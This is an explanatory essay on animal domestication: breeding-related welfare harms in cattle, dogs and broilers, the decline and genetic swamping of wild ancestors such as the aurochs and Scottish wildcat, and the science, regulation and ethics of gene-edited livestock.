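Experiments have produced different estimates of how much selection for milk reduces fertility. Rauw and colleagues describe one with 20 Holsteins, in which selected cows gave 10,814 kilograms of milk and took 217 days to conceive after calving, while unselected cows gave 6,912 kilograms and took 74 days. An experiment with 1,056 Jerseys found a much smaller gap, 110 days against 99, and one with 625 Holsteins found no difference in the trend over the years. Farm records cover far more cows, but they cannot cleanly separate the effects of biology from those of management,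 because farmers often deliberately delay mating their best milkers and give them more chances to conceive before culling them.

Failing to conceive may not distress a cow, though it can get her sent to slaughter. Mastitis, a painful udder infection, is more direct evidence about welfare. Rauw and colleagues collected genetic correlations between milk yield and mastitis, and most are between about 0.2 and 0.6, though one is negative.

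Breeding from a few famous bulls can also spread a harmful mutation unrelated to milk. Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief, a Holstein born in 1962, had about 16,000 daughters and half a million granddaughters. He carried a mutation in APAF1, a gene that embryos need to develop. One copy of the mutation does no obvious harm, but a calf that inherits two dies before birth. When two carriers mate, on average a quarter of their offspring die this way.

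Nobody noticed the deaths for decades, because a lost pregnancy looks like ordinary infertility. In 2011 Paul VanRaden and colleagues found a stretch of chromosome that many Holsteins carried in one copy but none carried in two. Heather Adams and colleagues traced the deaths to Chief's mutation in 2016 and estimated that it had killed about 525,000 unborn calves worldwide. They put the loss at $420 million, and the value of the extra milk from his genes at $30 billion. The calves may have died too early to suffer. Farmers can now test for the mutation and avoid mating two carriers, which prevents the deaths without editing the gene.

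### Flat-faced dogs

Breeders of bulldogs and pugs selected for the harmful trait itself, a shortened skull. The soft tissue inside did not shrink to match, so the tongue and soft palate crowd the airway. Many of these dogs also have very narrow nostrils. They snore, overheat easily and may collapse after exercise.

In 2015 Rowena Packer and colleagues measured the heads of several hundred dogs at a British veterinary hospital. They found the breathing disorder brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome only in dogs whose muzzles were less than half as long as the rest of the skull, and the risk rose steeply as the muzzle got shorter. In 2022 Dan O'Neill and colleagues compared the veterinary records of 2,662 English bulldogs with those of about 22,000 other dogs. The bulldogs had about 19 times the odds of being diagnosed with it.

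Even these records probably miss many cases. In an earlier study by Packer's group, 58% of owners whose dogs had clear signs of the disorder said their dog had no breathing problem. Many thought the noise was normal for the breed.

Pet dogs make it unusually easy to separate the effects of genes from those of living conditions, because a pug and a terrier may live in the same house and eat the same food. Obesity worsens pugs' breathing problems, but even thin pugs can have them because of the shape of their skulls.

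### What broader breeding goals have achieved

Geneticists reply that most of these harms come from selecting for too few traits. Rauw and colleagues recommended that breeders aim for animals with long productive lives and no signs of poor welfare, and accept slower gains in output. Groen Kennisnet, a Dutch source of agricultural teaching material, reports that breeders began to give health and fertility much more weight after about 2000.

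Breeders use an index that gives each animal one score, the weighted sum of its predicted merits for several traits. If high milk yield and poor fertility have a genetic correlation of 0.5, they usually go together, but some bulls have daughters with both high yield and good fertility, and an index helps breeders find those bulls. Since about 2010 breeders have also been able to predict a calf's merit from its DNA. This helps most with traits of low heritability, for which they once needed records from many daughters.

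In the United States, the official breeding index for dairy cattle has included the pregnancy rate of a bull's daughters since 2003. The genetic decline in Holstein fertility stopped and then began to reverse, while milk yields kept rising. Better feeding and hormone treatments that time insemination also helped cows conceive, so the improvement on farms is not all genetic. Still, breeding for higher yields did not have to make fertility worse. Similarly, researchers working with the broiler chicken breeding company Aviagen reported in 2012 that leg defects had become less common over 25 years in lines the company had selected for leg health as well as growth.

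Slower-growing broilers provide a more direct test. Mocz, Boulangé and colleagues (2026), in *Slower growth, indoor environmental enrichment, or covered veranda access*, raised 16,200 chicks to about 1.9 kilograms. The slower-growing strain, which gained 49 grams a day, lived in fairly plain pens. Fast-growing Ross 308 birds lived either in pens with platforms, perches and a dust bath, or in plain pens that opened onto a covered veranda.

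| Result at about 1.9 kg | Slower strain, plain pen | Fast strain, enriched pen | Fast strain, veranda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walked normally | 95% | 83% | 90% |
| Little or no footpad damage | 93% | 72% | 89% |
| Little or no hock burn | 44% | 69% | 83% |
| Died before slaughter | 2.4% | 3.5% | 3.3% |

The slower-growing birds walked better than those in the enriched pens, but they had more hock burns, which are sores from sitting on dirty litter. This was probably because they took about six days longer to reach the same weight. *Providing a gradient from low to high light intensity* also found worse hock burns in a slower-growing strain, but only once the birds reached 2.6 kilograms. The differences in deaths could have been due to chance.

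Post-mortem evidence is also mixed. AL-Saeedi, Thøfner and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death*, examined 2,508 birds that had died in 33 Danish flocks. About 2% of birds in both strains died between the first week and slaughter, though the slower-growing birds lived a week longer. Among the dead, 34% of the fast-growing birds had enlarged hearts, compared with 20% of the slower-growing ones, but kidney disease was more common in the slower-growing birds.

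These strains are slow only by modern standards. The slower birds in the French trial grew more than three times as fast as the 1957 strain did in Alberta, so neither study shows what a return to the old growth rate would do.

### Genes and housing

Neither trial can fully separate the effects of genes and housing. Mocz and colleagues had no fast-growing birds in plain pens without a veranda and no slower-growing birds in enriched ones, so they cannot tell how much of the better walking came from the strain. In the Danish trial, the two strains lived on different farms. A study would need to keep each strain in each kind of housing, with several flocks of each combination, to measure the two effects and see whether one changes the other.

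Breeding and housing probably interact. Van Marle-Köster and Visser (2021), in *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production*, conclude that the harm from selecting for output is often greater in intensive systems. A hen's keel may break because it is weak and she hits a perch. If either a stronger keel or a lower perch would have prevented the fracture, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of it was genetic. Researchers can instead ask which change would prevent more fractures, and how much harm it would do to the hen in other ways.

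Some harms come from breeding, and better housing could not prevent them. A pug would still have a short muzzle, and the parents of fast-growing broilers still could not eat freely and stay healthy. Hock burns, however, depend heavily on litter, and in the French trial the fast-growing birds with a veranda had the fewest.

### Which harms breeders correct

Breeding for human purposes does not have to cause these harms. People bred the 1957 chickens for meat, yet few had the shin-bone disease and their parents could eat nearly as much as they liked. The harm depends on which traits breeders select for, how strongly they select, and which traits they ignore.

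Breeders have the most reason to correct harms that cost them money. A dairy farmer with an infertile cow loses a calf and much of the next year's milk, so Holstein breeders had a strong motive to correct infertility. Hunger in the parents of broiler chickens costs the industry little, because rationing saves feed and keeps the birds fertile. Bulldog breeders have less financial reason to correct the flat face, because many buyers pay for it.

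Laws and buyers can make health one of the purposes people breed animals for. In 2019 the Kennel Club in Britain adopted a test in which a vet listens to a flat-faced dog's breathing before and after a brisk three-minute trot. Breeders can use the results to avoid breeding from the worst affected dogs, but the test is voluntary. AL-Saeedi and colleagues calculate that a Danish shed of slower-growing broilers produces about 75% as much meat a year as one packed with fast-growing birds, and the slower birds eat 12% more feed. Slower-growing birds still make up an estimated 29% of Danish production.

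## What happened to the wild ancestors?

Budiansky's case for domestication relies on a comparison with the animals that stayed wild. He could say that even a badly bred line still exists, while many wild species have dwindled or died out. The table compares eleven domesticated animals with their wild ancestors, though many of the figures are rough.

| Wild ancestor | Status today | Domesticated descendants | Main cause of decline |
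|---|---|---|---|
| Aurochs | Extinct since 1627 | 1.55 billion cattle | Hunting, loss of grazing |
| Wild horse of the western steppe | Extinct | About 60 million horses | Unclear; probably hunting and capture |
| Wild dromedary | Extinct for about 2,000 years | Over 35 million dromedaries | Unclear; probably hunting |
| Ancestor of the domestic Bactrian camel | Probably extinct | About 2 million camels | Unknown |
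| African wild ass | Perhaps under 200 adults | About 50 million donkeys | Hunting, competition with livestock |
| Bezoar goat | Widespread but declining | Over 1 billion goats | Hunting, competition with livestock |
| Red junglefowl | Widespread, often part domestic | 26 billion chickens | Loss of forest, interbreeding |
| Vicuña | Several hundred thousand, after near extinction | Several million alpacas | Hunting |
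| African wildcat | Widespread | Several hundred million cats | Interbreeding |
| Wild boar | Thriving | 1 billion pigs | No general decline |
| Grey wolf | Low hundreds of thousands, recovering in places | 700 million to 1 billion dogs | Killing by people |

The domesticated animals are far more numerous in every row, so on numbers alone Budiansky is right. But the animals that stayed wild did not always die out. Wild boar are still spreading in Europe, even though hunters shoot millions of them a year. Europe had at least 21,500 wolves in 2022, over 50% more than ten years earlier, though dogs descend from a different wolf population that has died out. The worst losses are among large plant-eaters of open country, where people graze livestock.

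### The last aurochs

The aurochs once lived from western Europe and North Africa to India and China. A large bull stood 1.8 metres at the shoulder. The species had disappeared from Britain by about 3,000 years ago, and by the thirteenth century the few left in Europe lived in the east.

In Poland, farmers and settlers cleared so much land that forest fell from about 46% of usable land in the year 1000 to 25% in 1400. This opened up grassland that should have suited aurochs, but farmers wanted the grass for their cattle. Animals in the open were also easy to hunt and probably damaged crops.

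Polish rulers reserved the hunting of aurochs for themselves. In 1288 a prince of Masovia, the region around Warsaw, let his serfs hunt various animals but not aurochs. The last known herd lived in the forest of Jaktorów, southwest of Warsaw. Słomski (2011), in *The Ancient Aurochs*, writes that King Sigismund I gave the herd his special protection and had it cared for and fed all year round. Royal rangers guarded the animals and put out hay in winter.

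The aurochs herd shrank anyway, with officials recording 38 animals in 1564, 24 in 1599 and four in 1601. By 1620 a single cow was left. She died in 1627, of natural causes according to the royal inspectors who visited three years later. A horn found in Sofia suggests that a few aurochs may have survived in Bulgaria for some decades longer.

Hunting and farming had confined the aurochs to one forest, where the herd competed with villagers' cattle for grazing. The fall from 24 animals to four in about two years suggests an epidemic, perhaps caught from the cattle, but nobody identified a disease at the time. The kings' protection probably helped the species last longer in Poland than in most of Europe, but it did not give the herd enough land to grow.

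### Wild horses and camels

Modern domestic horses descend from a line that lived on the steppe north of the Black and Caspian seas, and no wild population of that line remains. The last tarpan, a free-living horse of the same region, died in captivity in 1909. DNA from a nineteenth-century tarpan shows that it was a mixture of a native European line and horses closely related to the domestic line, so the tarpan was not simply the ancestor that people tamed.

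Zoologists long regarded Przewalski's horse of Mongolia as the last truly wild horse. In 2018 Charleen Gaunitz and colleagues sequenced 42 ancient horses, including 20 from Botai in Kazakhstan, where people seem to have kept horses. They found that Przewalski's horses descend from the Botai line. If the Botai horses were domestic, Przewalski's horses are feral and the world has no wild horses left.

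The evidence that people kept horses at Botai included traces of mare's milk in pots and wear on teeth that looked like damage from a bit. In 2021 William Taylor and Christina Barrón-Ortiz argued that the people of Botai had hunted wild horses and that the tooth wear was natural, since wild ice-age horses in North America had similar marks. Alan Outram and colleagues, who had made the original case, defended their interpretation. The later finding that Botai horses had begun to breed at shorter intervals supports them. Even so, Przewalski's horses could descend from wild relatives of the Botai herds rather than from escaped animals.

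Przewalski's horses are not the ancestors of today's domestic horses. They disappeared from the wild in the late 1960s, but zoos bred them and began returning some to Mongolia in 1992. The 2,000 or more alive now descend from about a dozen animals caught around 1900 and in the 1940s, along with at least one domestic mare.

The wild dromedary lived in Arabia and died out about 2,000 years ago, roughly a thousand years after people there domesticated it. Ancient DNA suggests that early herders added wild animals to their herds, which may have hastened the species' extinction in the wild. The only large free-living herds today are feral ones in Australia.

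About a thousand wild two-humped camels survive in the deserts of China and Mongolia. Their line separated from that of the domestic Bactrian camel hundreds of thousands of years before domestication, so they are not its ancestors, despite the resemblance. The domestic camel's ancestor has probably died out. Hunting, mining, drought and interbreeding with domestic camels threaten the surviving wild camels.

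### How interbreeding replaces a wild population

Introgression is the flow of genes from one population into another through repeated interbreeding. Genetic swamping is introgression so extensive that the receiving population is no longer genetically distinct. This can happen even while the number of animals living in a forest stays the same.

A small share of mixed matings is enough. Suppose that every year 10% of the litters in a wildcat population have a domestic father. Each kitten in those litters gets half its genes from him, so 5% of the genes in the new generation are newly domestic. The next generation keeps 95% of the wildcat ancestry that was left, and so on. If *d* is the share of litters with a domestic parent, the domestic share of ancestry after *n* generations is 1 − (1 − *d*/2)ⁿ. With a generation of three years, this gives:

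| Years | Generations | Domestic ancestry if 2% of litters are mixed | If 10% are mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 15 | 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 30 | 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 60 | 20 | 18% | 64% |

The calculation assumes that mixed kittens survive and breed as well as others. If only half as many of the kittens with a domestic father survived, the figure after 60 years would be about 41% instead of 64%. Natural selection can therefore slow the replacement, but new domestic genes enter the population every year as long as domestic animals keep arriving.

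### Junglefowl in museum drawers

Wu, Forcina and colleagues (2023) studied what red junglefowl were like before recent interbreeding with chickens. In *Historic samples reveal loss of wild genotype through domestic chicken introgression*, they compared DNA from the dried toe pads of 45 museum specimens, collected between 1874 and 1939, with DNA from modern junglefowl and from chickens ranging from village birds to commercial breeds.

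One test used genetic variants that chickens carry but a more distant relative, the Chinese bamboo partridge, does not. If junglefowl had not recently interbred with chickens, museum specimens and modern birds should share these variants with chickens about equally often. The modern birds shared significantly more. The test measures only the increase in domestic ancestry since the museum birds lived, because those birds may have had some too.

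The size of the increase is less certain. One method estimated the domestic share at 20% to 50% in most of the 15 modern birds. Another gave 83% to 96% for birds from northern Thailand, northeast India and southwest China, and 5% to 97% for those from Singapore. When Wu and colleagues used only commercial breeds to represent chickens, the second method's estimates fell to between 30% and 70%. Some of the village birds they had first counted as chickens were of doubtful origin, which could have inflated the earlier estimates.

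They also report that the junglefowl subspecies from which chickens probably descend has only a tenth of its former genetic diversity, and they blame the spread of uniform domestic genes. Mixing alone cannot easily explain such a large fall. If half the population's ancestry were domestic and mating were random, a quarter of the positions in the genome would still have two wild copies, and those alone would preserve a quarter of the old diversity. Inbreeding could account for part of the difference. Damage to old DNA could too, because it can look like genetic variation, although the team corrected for it and found no sign that it had biased their results.

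Some wild junglefowl still have little domestic ancestry. *Historic and modern genomes unveil a domestic introgression gradient* found that junglefowl in different parts of Singapore ranged from largely wild to largely domestic in ancestry, and that conservation staff could identify the wilder ones by appearance.

### Scottish wildcats

The Scottish wildcat is a European wildcat, a relative of the house cat's African ancestor. Domestic cats reached Britain more than 2,000 years ago, but *Genetic swamping of the critically endangered Scottish wildcat was recent* (Howard-McCombe, Jamieson and colleagues, 2023) found that they hardly interbred with wildcats until the second half of the twentieth century. A companion study of ancient cats also found little mixing in earlier periods.

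The length of the domestic stretches in Scottish wildcats' DNA indicates when they began interbreeding with domestic cats. A kitten with a domestic father inherits whole domestic chromosomes from him. When it breeds, each pair of chromosomes swaps sections, so the domestic stretches get shorter with each generation. In 36 Scottish cats, these lengths suggest that interbreeding began about nine generations earlier on average, between the late 1950s and the mid-1990s. Museum specimens support the date, since none from before 1956 had more than about 5% domestic ancestry. All 30 wild-living cats sampled between 1997 and 2018 had some domestic ancestry, and across the modern cats it ranged from 11% to 74%.

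The wildcats had already been in decline since the mid-nineteenth century. People had persecuted them and cleared their habitat, and where wildcats are scarce, they have trouble finding each other to mate. NatureScot, Scotland's nature agency, therefore says interbreeding may be a symptom of small numbers rather than the primary cause of the decline.

Disease may then have speeded up the swamping. The hybrids had more domestic DNA than expected in a region full of immune genes, perhaps because domestic cats spread infections and kittens with domestic immune genes were more likely to survive them. Genes near the useful ones would have spread too, including some that suit a house cat better than a wildcat. Howard-McCombe and colleagues found no region where selection had clearly favoured the wildcat version. They call the Scottish population "genomically extinct" because no unmixed animals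 remain.

### Farmed salmon in Norwegian rivers

Between 200,000 and 300,000 farmed salmon escape in Norway each year, according to *Identifying escaped farmed salmon from fish scales using deep learning*, and some swim up rivers to spawn with wild fish. *Genetic Markers for Tracing Introgression of Farmed Atlantic Salmon (Salmo salar)* reports that researchers have found farmed ancestry in about two-thirds of 250 Norwegian populations.

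Interbreeding between escaped farmed salmon and wild salmon was hard to measure at first, because farmed salmon were only about ten generations removed from wild Norwegian ones. *Atlantic salmon populations invaded by farmed escapees* tracked river populations over time using a set of DNA markers that together distinguish farmed from wild fish. The populations that had changed most genetically had also become most like farmed fish, which random change would not explain.

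In the River Alta, in northern Norway, escaped farmed salmon made up between 0% and 22% of the adult salmon caught in autumn from 1991 to 2018. *Selection against individuals from genetic introgression of escaped farmed salmon* followed young fish that had hatched in the same year and found that farmed ancestry became rarer as they grew older, which suggests that fish with farmed ancestry died at a higher rate. Farmed genes seem to be a handicap in this river, whereas some domestic genes appear to help Scottish wildcats. Wild salmon in Norway have declined by more than half since the 1980s, and escapes are one of several likely causes.

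### Would people have displaced the ancestors anyway?

Hunting and farming have also destroyed species that nobody domesticated, so large animals that people like to eat were in danger whether or not people kept livestock. The European bison, or wisent, is the closest comparison to the aurochs because it is a wild ox of similar size that lived in many of the same places. Hunters and poachers had killed the last wild ones by 1927, and the species survives only because some were in zoos. Horses died out in the Americas about 10,000 years ago, thousands of years before anyone domesticated a horse.

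The wisent outlasted the aurochs by three centuries. It probably made more use of forest, while the aurochs depended on the open grazing that farmers wanted. Poland has 114 places named after the aurochs and only 22 named after the wisent, which suggests that people met aurochs more often. Without cattle, farmers would still have cleared land for crops and hunted, but they would have needed much less pasture, and the last aurochs herd could not have caught a cattle disease. Domestication probably made the extinction of the aurochs faster and more likely, though it was not the only cause.

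Domestication's contribution is clearer for wildcats and junglefowl. Without domestic cats, Scottish wildcats might still have become very rare, but the survivors would have been wildcats rather than hybrids. A rare population can recover if people stop killing it, as the vicuña did after governments restricted hunting in the 1960s and 1970s. Once all the remaining animals are hybrids, protecting them from hunters is not enough to restore the wild population.

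Cattle did better than aurochs partly because people gave cattle the aurochs' grazing land, which weakens the success view's comparison of the two. The fate of the aurochs is therefore poor evidence of how wild cattle would have fared if people had never kept any. It better supports the claim that staying wild became more dangerous once some animals had been domesticated.

### Cattle bred to look like aurochs

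The aurochs survives in the sense that cattle descend from it, but most of the aurochs alive at the time of domestication probably have few or no living descendants. Geneticists estimate that most of the world's cattle, apart from the humped zebu of South Asia, trace back to about 80 female aurochs in the Near East. Wild aurochs sometimes mated with domestic herds later, and British and Irish breeds share some variants with a 6,750-year-old aurochs from England.

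In the 1920s the German zoo directors Heinz and Lutz Heck tried to recreate the aurochs by crossing cattle breeds that each resembled it in some way, a method called breeding back. A Heck bull stands about 1.4 metres high, much shorter than a large aurochs, and some older breeds look at least as much like one. The Tauros Programme, a Dutch project that began in 2008, is crossing hardy breeds for the same purpose. Breeders select for horns, coat and build, and can get all of these right without restoring the aurochs's genes. They also cannot select for gene variants that no living cattle carry.

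Heck cattle have recovered some of the aurochs' independence. In the 1980s the Dutch released a herd in Oostvaardersplassen, a fenced nature reserve, and largely left it alone. Many of the animals starved in the cold winters of 2005 and 2010, and the policy of not interfering ended in 2018. The cattle could feed themselves and breed, but the fence kept them from moving elsewhere in a hard winter, as aurochs could have done.

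The Scottish wildcat's prospects are better, because nearly all of its DNA still exists. Howard-McCombe and colleagues found all but 0.13% of the wildcat genome across the cats they sampled. Captive wildcats average 18% domestic ancestry, and *How admixed captive breeding populations could be rescued using local ancestry information* proposes reading each cat's DNA and choosing mates so that the kittens inherit more wildcat DNA. After enough generations, the cats could be close to what wildcats were before the interbreeding. But breeders might have to keep some domestic immune genes, because released wildcats would still be exposed to diseases from domestic cats.

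## Does gene editing change the terms of keeping animals?

Dairy breeders already routinely choose mates by reading the animals' DNA, as conservationists may do with captive wildcats. Genome editing changes chosen DNA letters directly, usually with a tool called CRISPR, so a breeder doesn't have to wait for a calf that happens to be born with them.

### How breeding sped up

A dairy bull gives no milk, so breeders used to judge him by his daughters. In a progeny test, they used his semen on a sample of cows, waited for his daughters to grow up and calve, and recorded their milk. By then he was at least five. Artificial insemination made the wait worthwhile, because frozen semen let a proven bull go on fathering calves after his death. But the tests were expensive, which limited how many young bulls breeders could try, as *Genomic Selection for Any Dairy Breeding Program via Optimized Investment*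 points out.

Genomic selection scores young animals from their DNA. Statisticians start with thousands of cattle that have both DNA tests and performance records. A chip reads each animal's DNA at tens of thousands of points where cattle differ, and the statisticians estimate how much each variant raises or lowers milk yield. They can then score a newborn calf, which has no performance records, by adding up the effects of its variants. According to *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle*, the first official scores for American Holsteins and Jerseys came out in January 2009, and within a few years most matings used bulls that had only a DNA score.

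Those scores are less accurate than a progeny test, but they save years. Yearly progress is i × a × σ ÷ L, where i is how strictly breeders select, a is the accuracy of their predictions (from 0 to 1), σ is how much animals vary in genetic merit, and L is the average age of the parents when their offspring are born. Suppose a is 0.85 and L is seven years with a progeny test, while a is 0.7 and L is three years with a DNA score. If i and σ stay the same, progress through the bulls nearly doubles, because 0.7 ÷ 3 is almost twice 0.85 ÷ 7.

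In American Holsteins, the age at which bulls fathered the next generation of breeding bulls fell from about seven years to about three within five years after genomic selection began, according to *The effectiveness of genomic selection for milk production traits*. The age of ordinary cows' mothers hardly changed. Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues (2019) found that yearly genetic progress in French bulls rose by 33% in Holsteins, 50% in Montbéliardes and 71% in Normandes, as reported in *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain*.

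With shorter generations, a population also loses genetic variety faster, even if each generation loses no more than before. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* reports that the average inbreeding of North American Holsteins, measured from their DNA, rose from 0.12 in 2011 to 0.15 in 2016.

### Years to make a herd hornless

Horned cows injure people and one another, so farmers usually burn off the horn buds of dairy calves with a hot iron, often without pain relief. Some cattle, including Angus, have a gene variant that prevents horns, and one copy is enough.

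To move this variant from Angus into Holsteins, a breeder first crosses the two breeds, producing calves that are half Angus. Four more rounds of mating the hornless calves to Holsteins bring the Angus share down to about 3%. A sixth round, between two carriers, can produce a bull with two copies of the variant, whose calves will all be hornless. If the breeder also wants to keep milk yields up, each round takes about seven years with progeny testing or three with DNA scores. An edited Holstein bull could have two copies from the start and produce semen about two years after the laboratory made the embryo. In every case, the bull's daughters then need about seven years to replace the cows in a herd.

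| Method | Years to produce the bull | Years to replace the herd | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progeny testing | 42 | 7 | 49 |
| Genomic selection | 18 | 7 | 25 |
| Genome editing | 2 | 7 | 9 |

These figures are rough, and the one for editing assumes the edit works the first time. Crossing can also be faster, because horns show early. A breeder who ignored milk production could mate each bull at about a year old and finish the six rounds in around 12 years. Some Holsteins are naturally hornless, so breeders don't have to start from Angus.

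Gene editing makes the greatest difference when no animal in the breed, or in the species, has the variant people want. It is not a shortcut to higher milk yield, which depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects.

### How an edited animal is made, and what goes wrong

CRISPR combines a protein that cuts DNA with a guide molecule that matches about 20 letters of the target. The cell repairs the cut but often loses a few letters, which can disable a gene. To write in a particular sequence, the laboratory supplies a template for the cell to copy. Technicians can inject these tools into a one-cell embryo and transfer the embryo to a surrogate mother. They can also edit cells in a dish, pick one with the right change and clone an animal from it.

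If the protein keeps cutting after an injected embryo has divided, the animal may be a mosaic, with different edits in different cells. Its blood may carry the edit while its sperm do not. Cloning avoids this because every cell in the animal descends from one edited cell, but most cloned cattle embryos die before birth, and some calves are oversized or have weak hearts and lungs. With either method, the protein may also cut a stretch of DNA that resembles the target. Every calf has some new mutations, so a stray edit is not necessarily dangerous, but the laboratory has to look for it.

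The best-known error occurred at the target site. Recombinetics, a company in Minnesota, used an older editing tool to put the hornless variant into dairy cattle cells, and cloned two bulls from them in 2015. It supplied the template for the edit on a plasmid, a ring of bacterial DNA. The company checked for unintended edits elsewhere in the genome but not for plasmid DNA. In 2019 Alexis Norris and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) searched the published genome data and found that the plasmid, including its antibiotic resistance genes, had been inserted beside the hornless variant in one of the bulls.

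Researchers at the University of California, Davis, mated that bull, Buri, with horned cows. All six calves were hornless and healthy, though some had inherited the bacterial DNA. Others had inherited his copy without it, so ordinary breeding could have removed it in one generation. But a plan to build a hornless herd in Brazil collapsed, and the episode weakened the claim that gene editing only does what breeders could have done more slowly.

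### Pigs, cattle, fish and hens

Porcine reproductive and respiratory syndrome (PRRS) makes sows miscarry and kills piglets. The virus that causes it uses a protein called CD163 to infect immune cells. Health Canada's *Novel food information* explains that gene editing deletes a small part of the CD163 gene, which removes the section of the protein that the virus needs. The University of Edinburgh's *Engineering PRRS-resistant pigs* reports that edited pigs stayed completely resistant and showed no harm to their health. A pig needs the deletion in both copies of the gene to be resistant, so breeders have to build up the edit in both parents' lines.

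The FDA approved the edit on 30 April 2025, according to its developer, the pig breeding company PIC (2025). PIC reports that Brazil, Colombia, Argentina and the Dominican Republic have decided to treat the pigs like any others. Canada followed on 23 January 2026; Health Canada found the meat as safe and nutritious as other pork (*Canada approves pigs resistant to porcine reproductive and respiratory syndrome viruses*, 2026). Approval has not yet led to sales. PIC's parent company, Genus, says that a successful launch in North America also depends on export markets, particularly Mexico and Japan. Regulatory decisions on the pigs were still pending in July 2026, according to Quartr's *Genus (GNS) Trading update summary*.

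Heat-tolerant cattle faced fewer regulatory requirements. Senepol cattle from the Caribbean have a natural variant that gives them a short, slick coat, and a subsidiary of Recombinetics made a similar edit in beef cattle. In March 2022 the FDA judged two of these animals and their offspring low-risk and said it would not require formal approval before sale. In Japan, a company has sold edited fish since 2021, including red sea bream that grow more muscle and tiger puffer fish whose edit removes a limit on appetite. The puffer fish eat more and grow faster, the same traits breeders selected for to produce the modern broiler.

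Israeli researchers working with the company Huminn have edited hens so that their male embryos can be stopped from developing. A hen passes her Z chromosome only to her sons and her W chromosome only to her daughters. The team put a lethal, light-activated gene on the hen's Z chromosome, so several hours of blue light stop the male embryos early while the females develop as usual. A hatchery would then have no male chicks to kill. The daughters lay the eggs people eat, and they don't inherit the edit. Regulators have to decide whether those eggs count as genetically modified food because the hens' mother was edited.

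### England's rules

The UK Parliament's *Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023* (2023) covers both plants and animals, but ministers have put it into effect only for plants. "Precision bred" means the change could have come about through traditional breeding. The PRRS deletion would probably qualify, but the light-activated gene probably would not. In Hansard's *Draft Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Regulations 2025 Debate* (2025), the minister said the government had not decided what to do about animals and was still doing research for the Act's animal welfare declaration. The declaration would require a company to state that it does not expect the edited trait to harm the animal or its offspring.

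In the same debate, Neil Hudson, a member of Parliament, pressed the minister about birds that resist avian flu. Scientists at Edinburgh's Roslin Institute had reported in 2023 that nine of ten edited chickens stayed uninfected after a normal dose of the virus. At a much higher dose, half of them caught it, and the virus had mutated in ways that helped it overcome the edit, so a single edit may not protect a flock for long.

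No edited animal is on sale as food in the UK, and in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland the law still classes such animals as genetically modified, according to the Food Standards Agency's *Precision breeding*. In June 2026 the High Court upheld a challenge to the rules for edited plants in *Beyond GM & Ors v Secretary of State* (Johnson, 2026). It found that officials had wrongly advised the minister about his powers over labelling, according to CITP's *EU's greenlight on the new gene editing regulation and its implications*.

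A trade deal with the EU may settle the matter before English ministers do. The European Commission's *Draft Agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom* would have the UK follow EU rules on animal breeding and genetically modified organisms, except in exempted areas. It should apply from 1 March 2028, according to the UK Government's *UK-EU SPS agreement*. The EU's new, looser rules on gene editing cover only plants. *Has agri-food innovation taken a bullet?* (Morrison, 2026) reports that England can keep its own regime until 2028, but that the regime's future after that is uncertain.

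### Thompson's blind chickens

Edits that spare calves dehorning with a hot iron, or piglets a fatal disease, are plainly good for the animals. The ethical dispute is mainly about edits that would fit animals to bad conditions. The American philosopher Paul Thompson used the example of a strain of chickens that are blind from birth. Crowded hens peck and injure one another, and blind hens seem to do this less. In *The Opposite of Human Enhancement* (2008), Thompson called deliberately removing a capacity such as sight "disenhancement".

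Thompson raised blind hens as a puzzle, not a recommendation. If only suffering matters, and farmers will crowd hens anyway, a farm with blind hens is better than one with sighted hens. Yet most people find the idea repellent. Either their reaction is a mistake, or something besides suffering matters.

It is uncertain whether blind hens suffer less. In 2011 Sarah Collins and colleagues compared blind and sighted chickens and found that the blind ones were worse at staying together and developed odd habits, such as walking in circles and pecking at the air. Less pecking at other hens is good evidence of fewer wounds, but not of a better life overall.

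Adam Shriver made a more direct proposal in *Knocking Out Pain in Livestock* (2009). He argued that if people will not give up factory farming, they ought to replace its animals with ones that mind pain less. Pain has a sensory part, through which an animal feels where and how badly it is hurt, and an emotional part, which makes the hurt unpleasant. People on morphine sometimes say they still feel a pain but no longer mind it. Researchers had bred mice without certain genes that are active in a brain region involved in the unpleasantness. The mice still pulled away from something painful but were less inclined to avoid it later.

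A pig edited to feel no pain could still be frightened, bored, hungry or short of breath. It might also neglect an injury, as people born unable to feel pain burn themselves and walk on broken bones. A farmer would find it harder to tell when the pig was ill.

Shriver's argument also assumes that conditions would stay the same. Distress costs farmers money when it leads to wounds, illness or poor growth, so an edit that removes those costs makes further crowding cheaper. If an edit cut each hen's suffering by a third and the farmer then kept 50% more hens, the shed would contain as much suffering as before, even if the extra crowding did no harm. Vaccines and antibiotics similarly made it cheaper to crowd chickens. Resistance to PRRS could do the same for pigs, although that is a poor reason to let piglets die of the disease.

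A useful test is whether the edit would still benefit a well-kept animal. A cow on good pasture is better off if her horn buds never had to be burned, and a free-range pig gains from resisting PRRS. A hen in a spacious yard would lose a great deal by being blind. The short coat is harder to judge because it helps cattle in a heatwave but would also let a feedlot owner save money on shade. England's welfare declaration covers the effects of the trait, which are not quite the same as what the trait would allow a farmer to do.

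### If the altered animal is content

Bernard Rollin, another American philosopher, thought that changing an animal's nature was not wrong in itself. He argued that if farmers would not give hens nests, hens with no urge to nest would be better off than frustrated hens, though giving hens the nests would be better still. He also required that altered animals be no worse off than the stock they came from.

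Gene editing partly avoids the non-identity problem, which arises in breeding because a different mating would have produced a different animal. If a laboratory blinds a hen by editing her as a one-cell embryo, the same hen could have hatched with her sight, so she has a straightforward complaint if she would otherwise have had a decent life. The problem still applies to her descendants, because they come from ordinary matings.

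Suppose a later hen is like the pig in Palmer's test case, healthy and content in a cage because she has no wish to roam, nest or forage. On Cochrane's view of liberty, keeping her in the cage does not wrong her. One can still object that she probably enjoys very little, because she lacks the capacities that make a cage unpleasant for ordinary hens and a yard enjoyable. That is a reason to breed ordinary hens and give them a yard, but it does not show that anyone has wronged the hen in the cage.

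Dependent agency requires keepers to offer an animal alternatives and watch what it does. Donaldson and Kymlicka could also object that this is little use if the keeper has already designed the animal to prefer what the keeper meant to provide. The hen's contentment is real, but it is no longer independent evidence that her keeper has treated her well, and she has lost the one means of objecting that other hens have.

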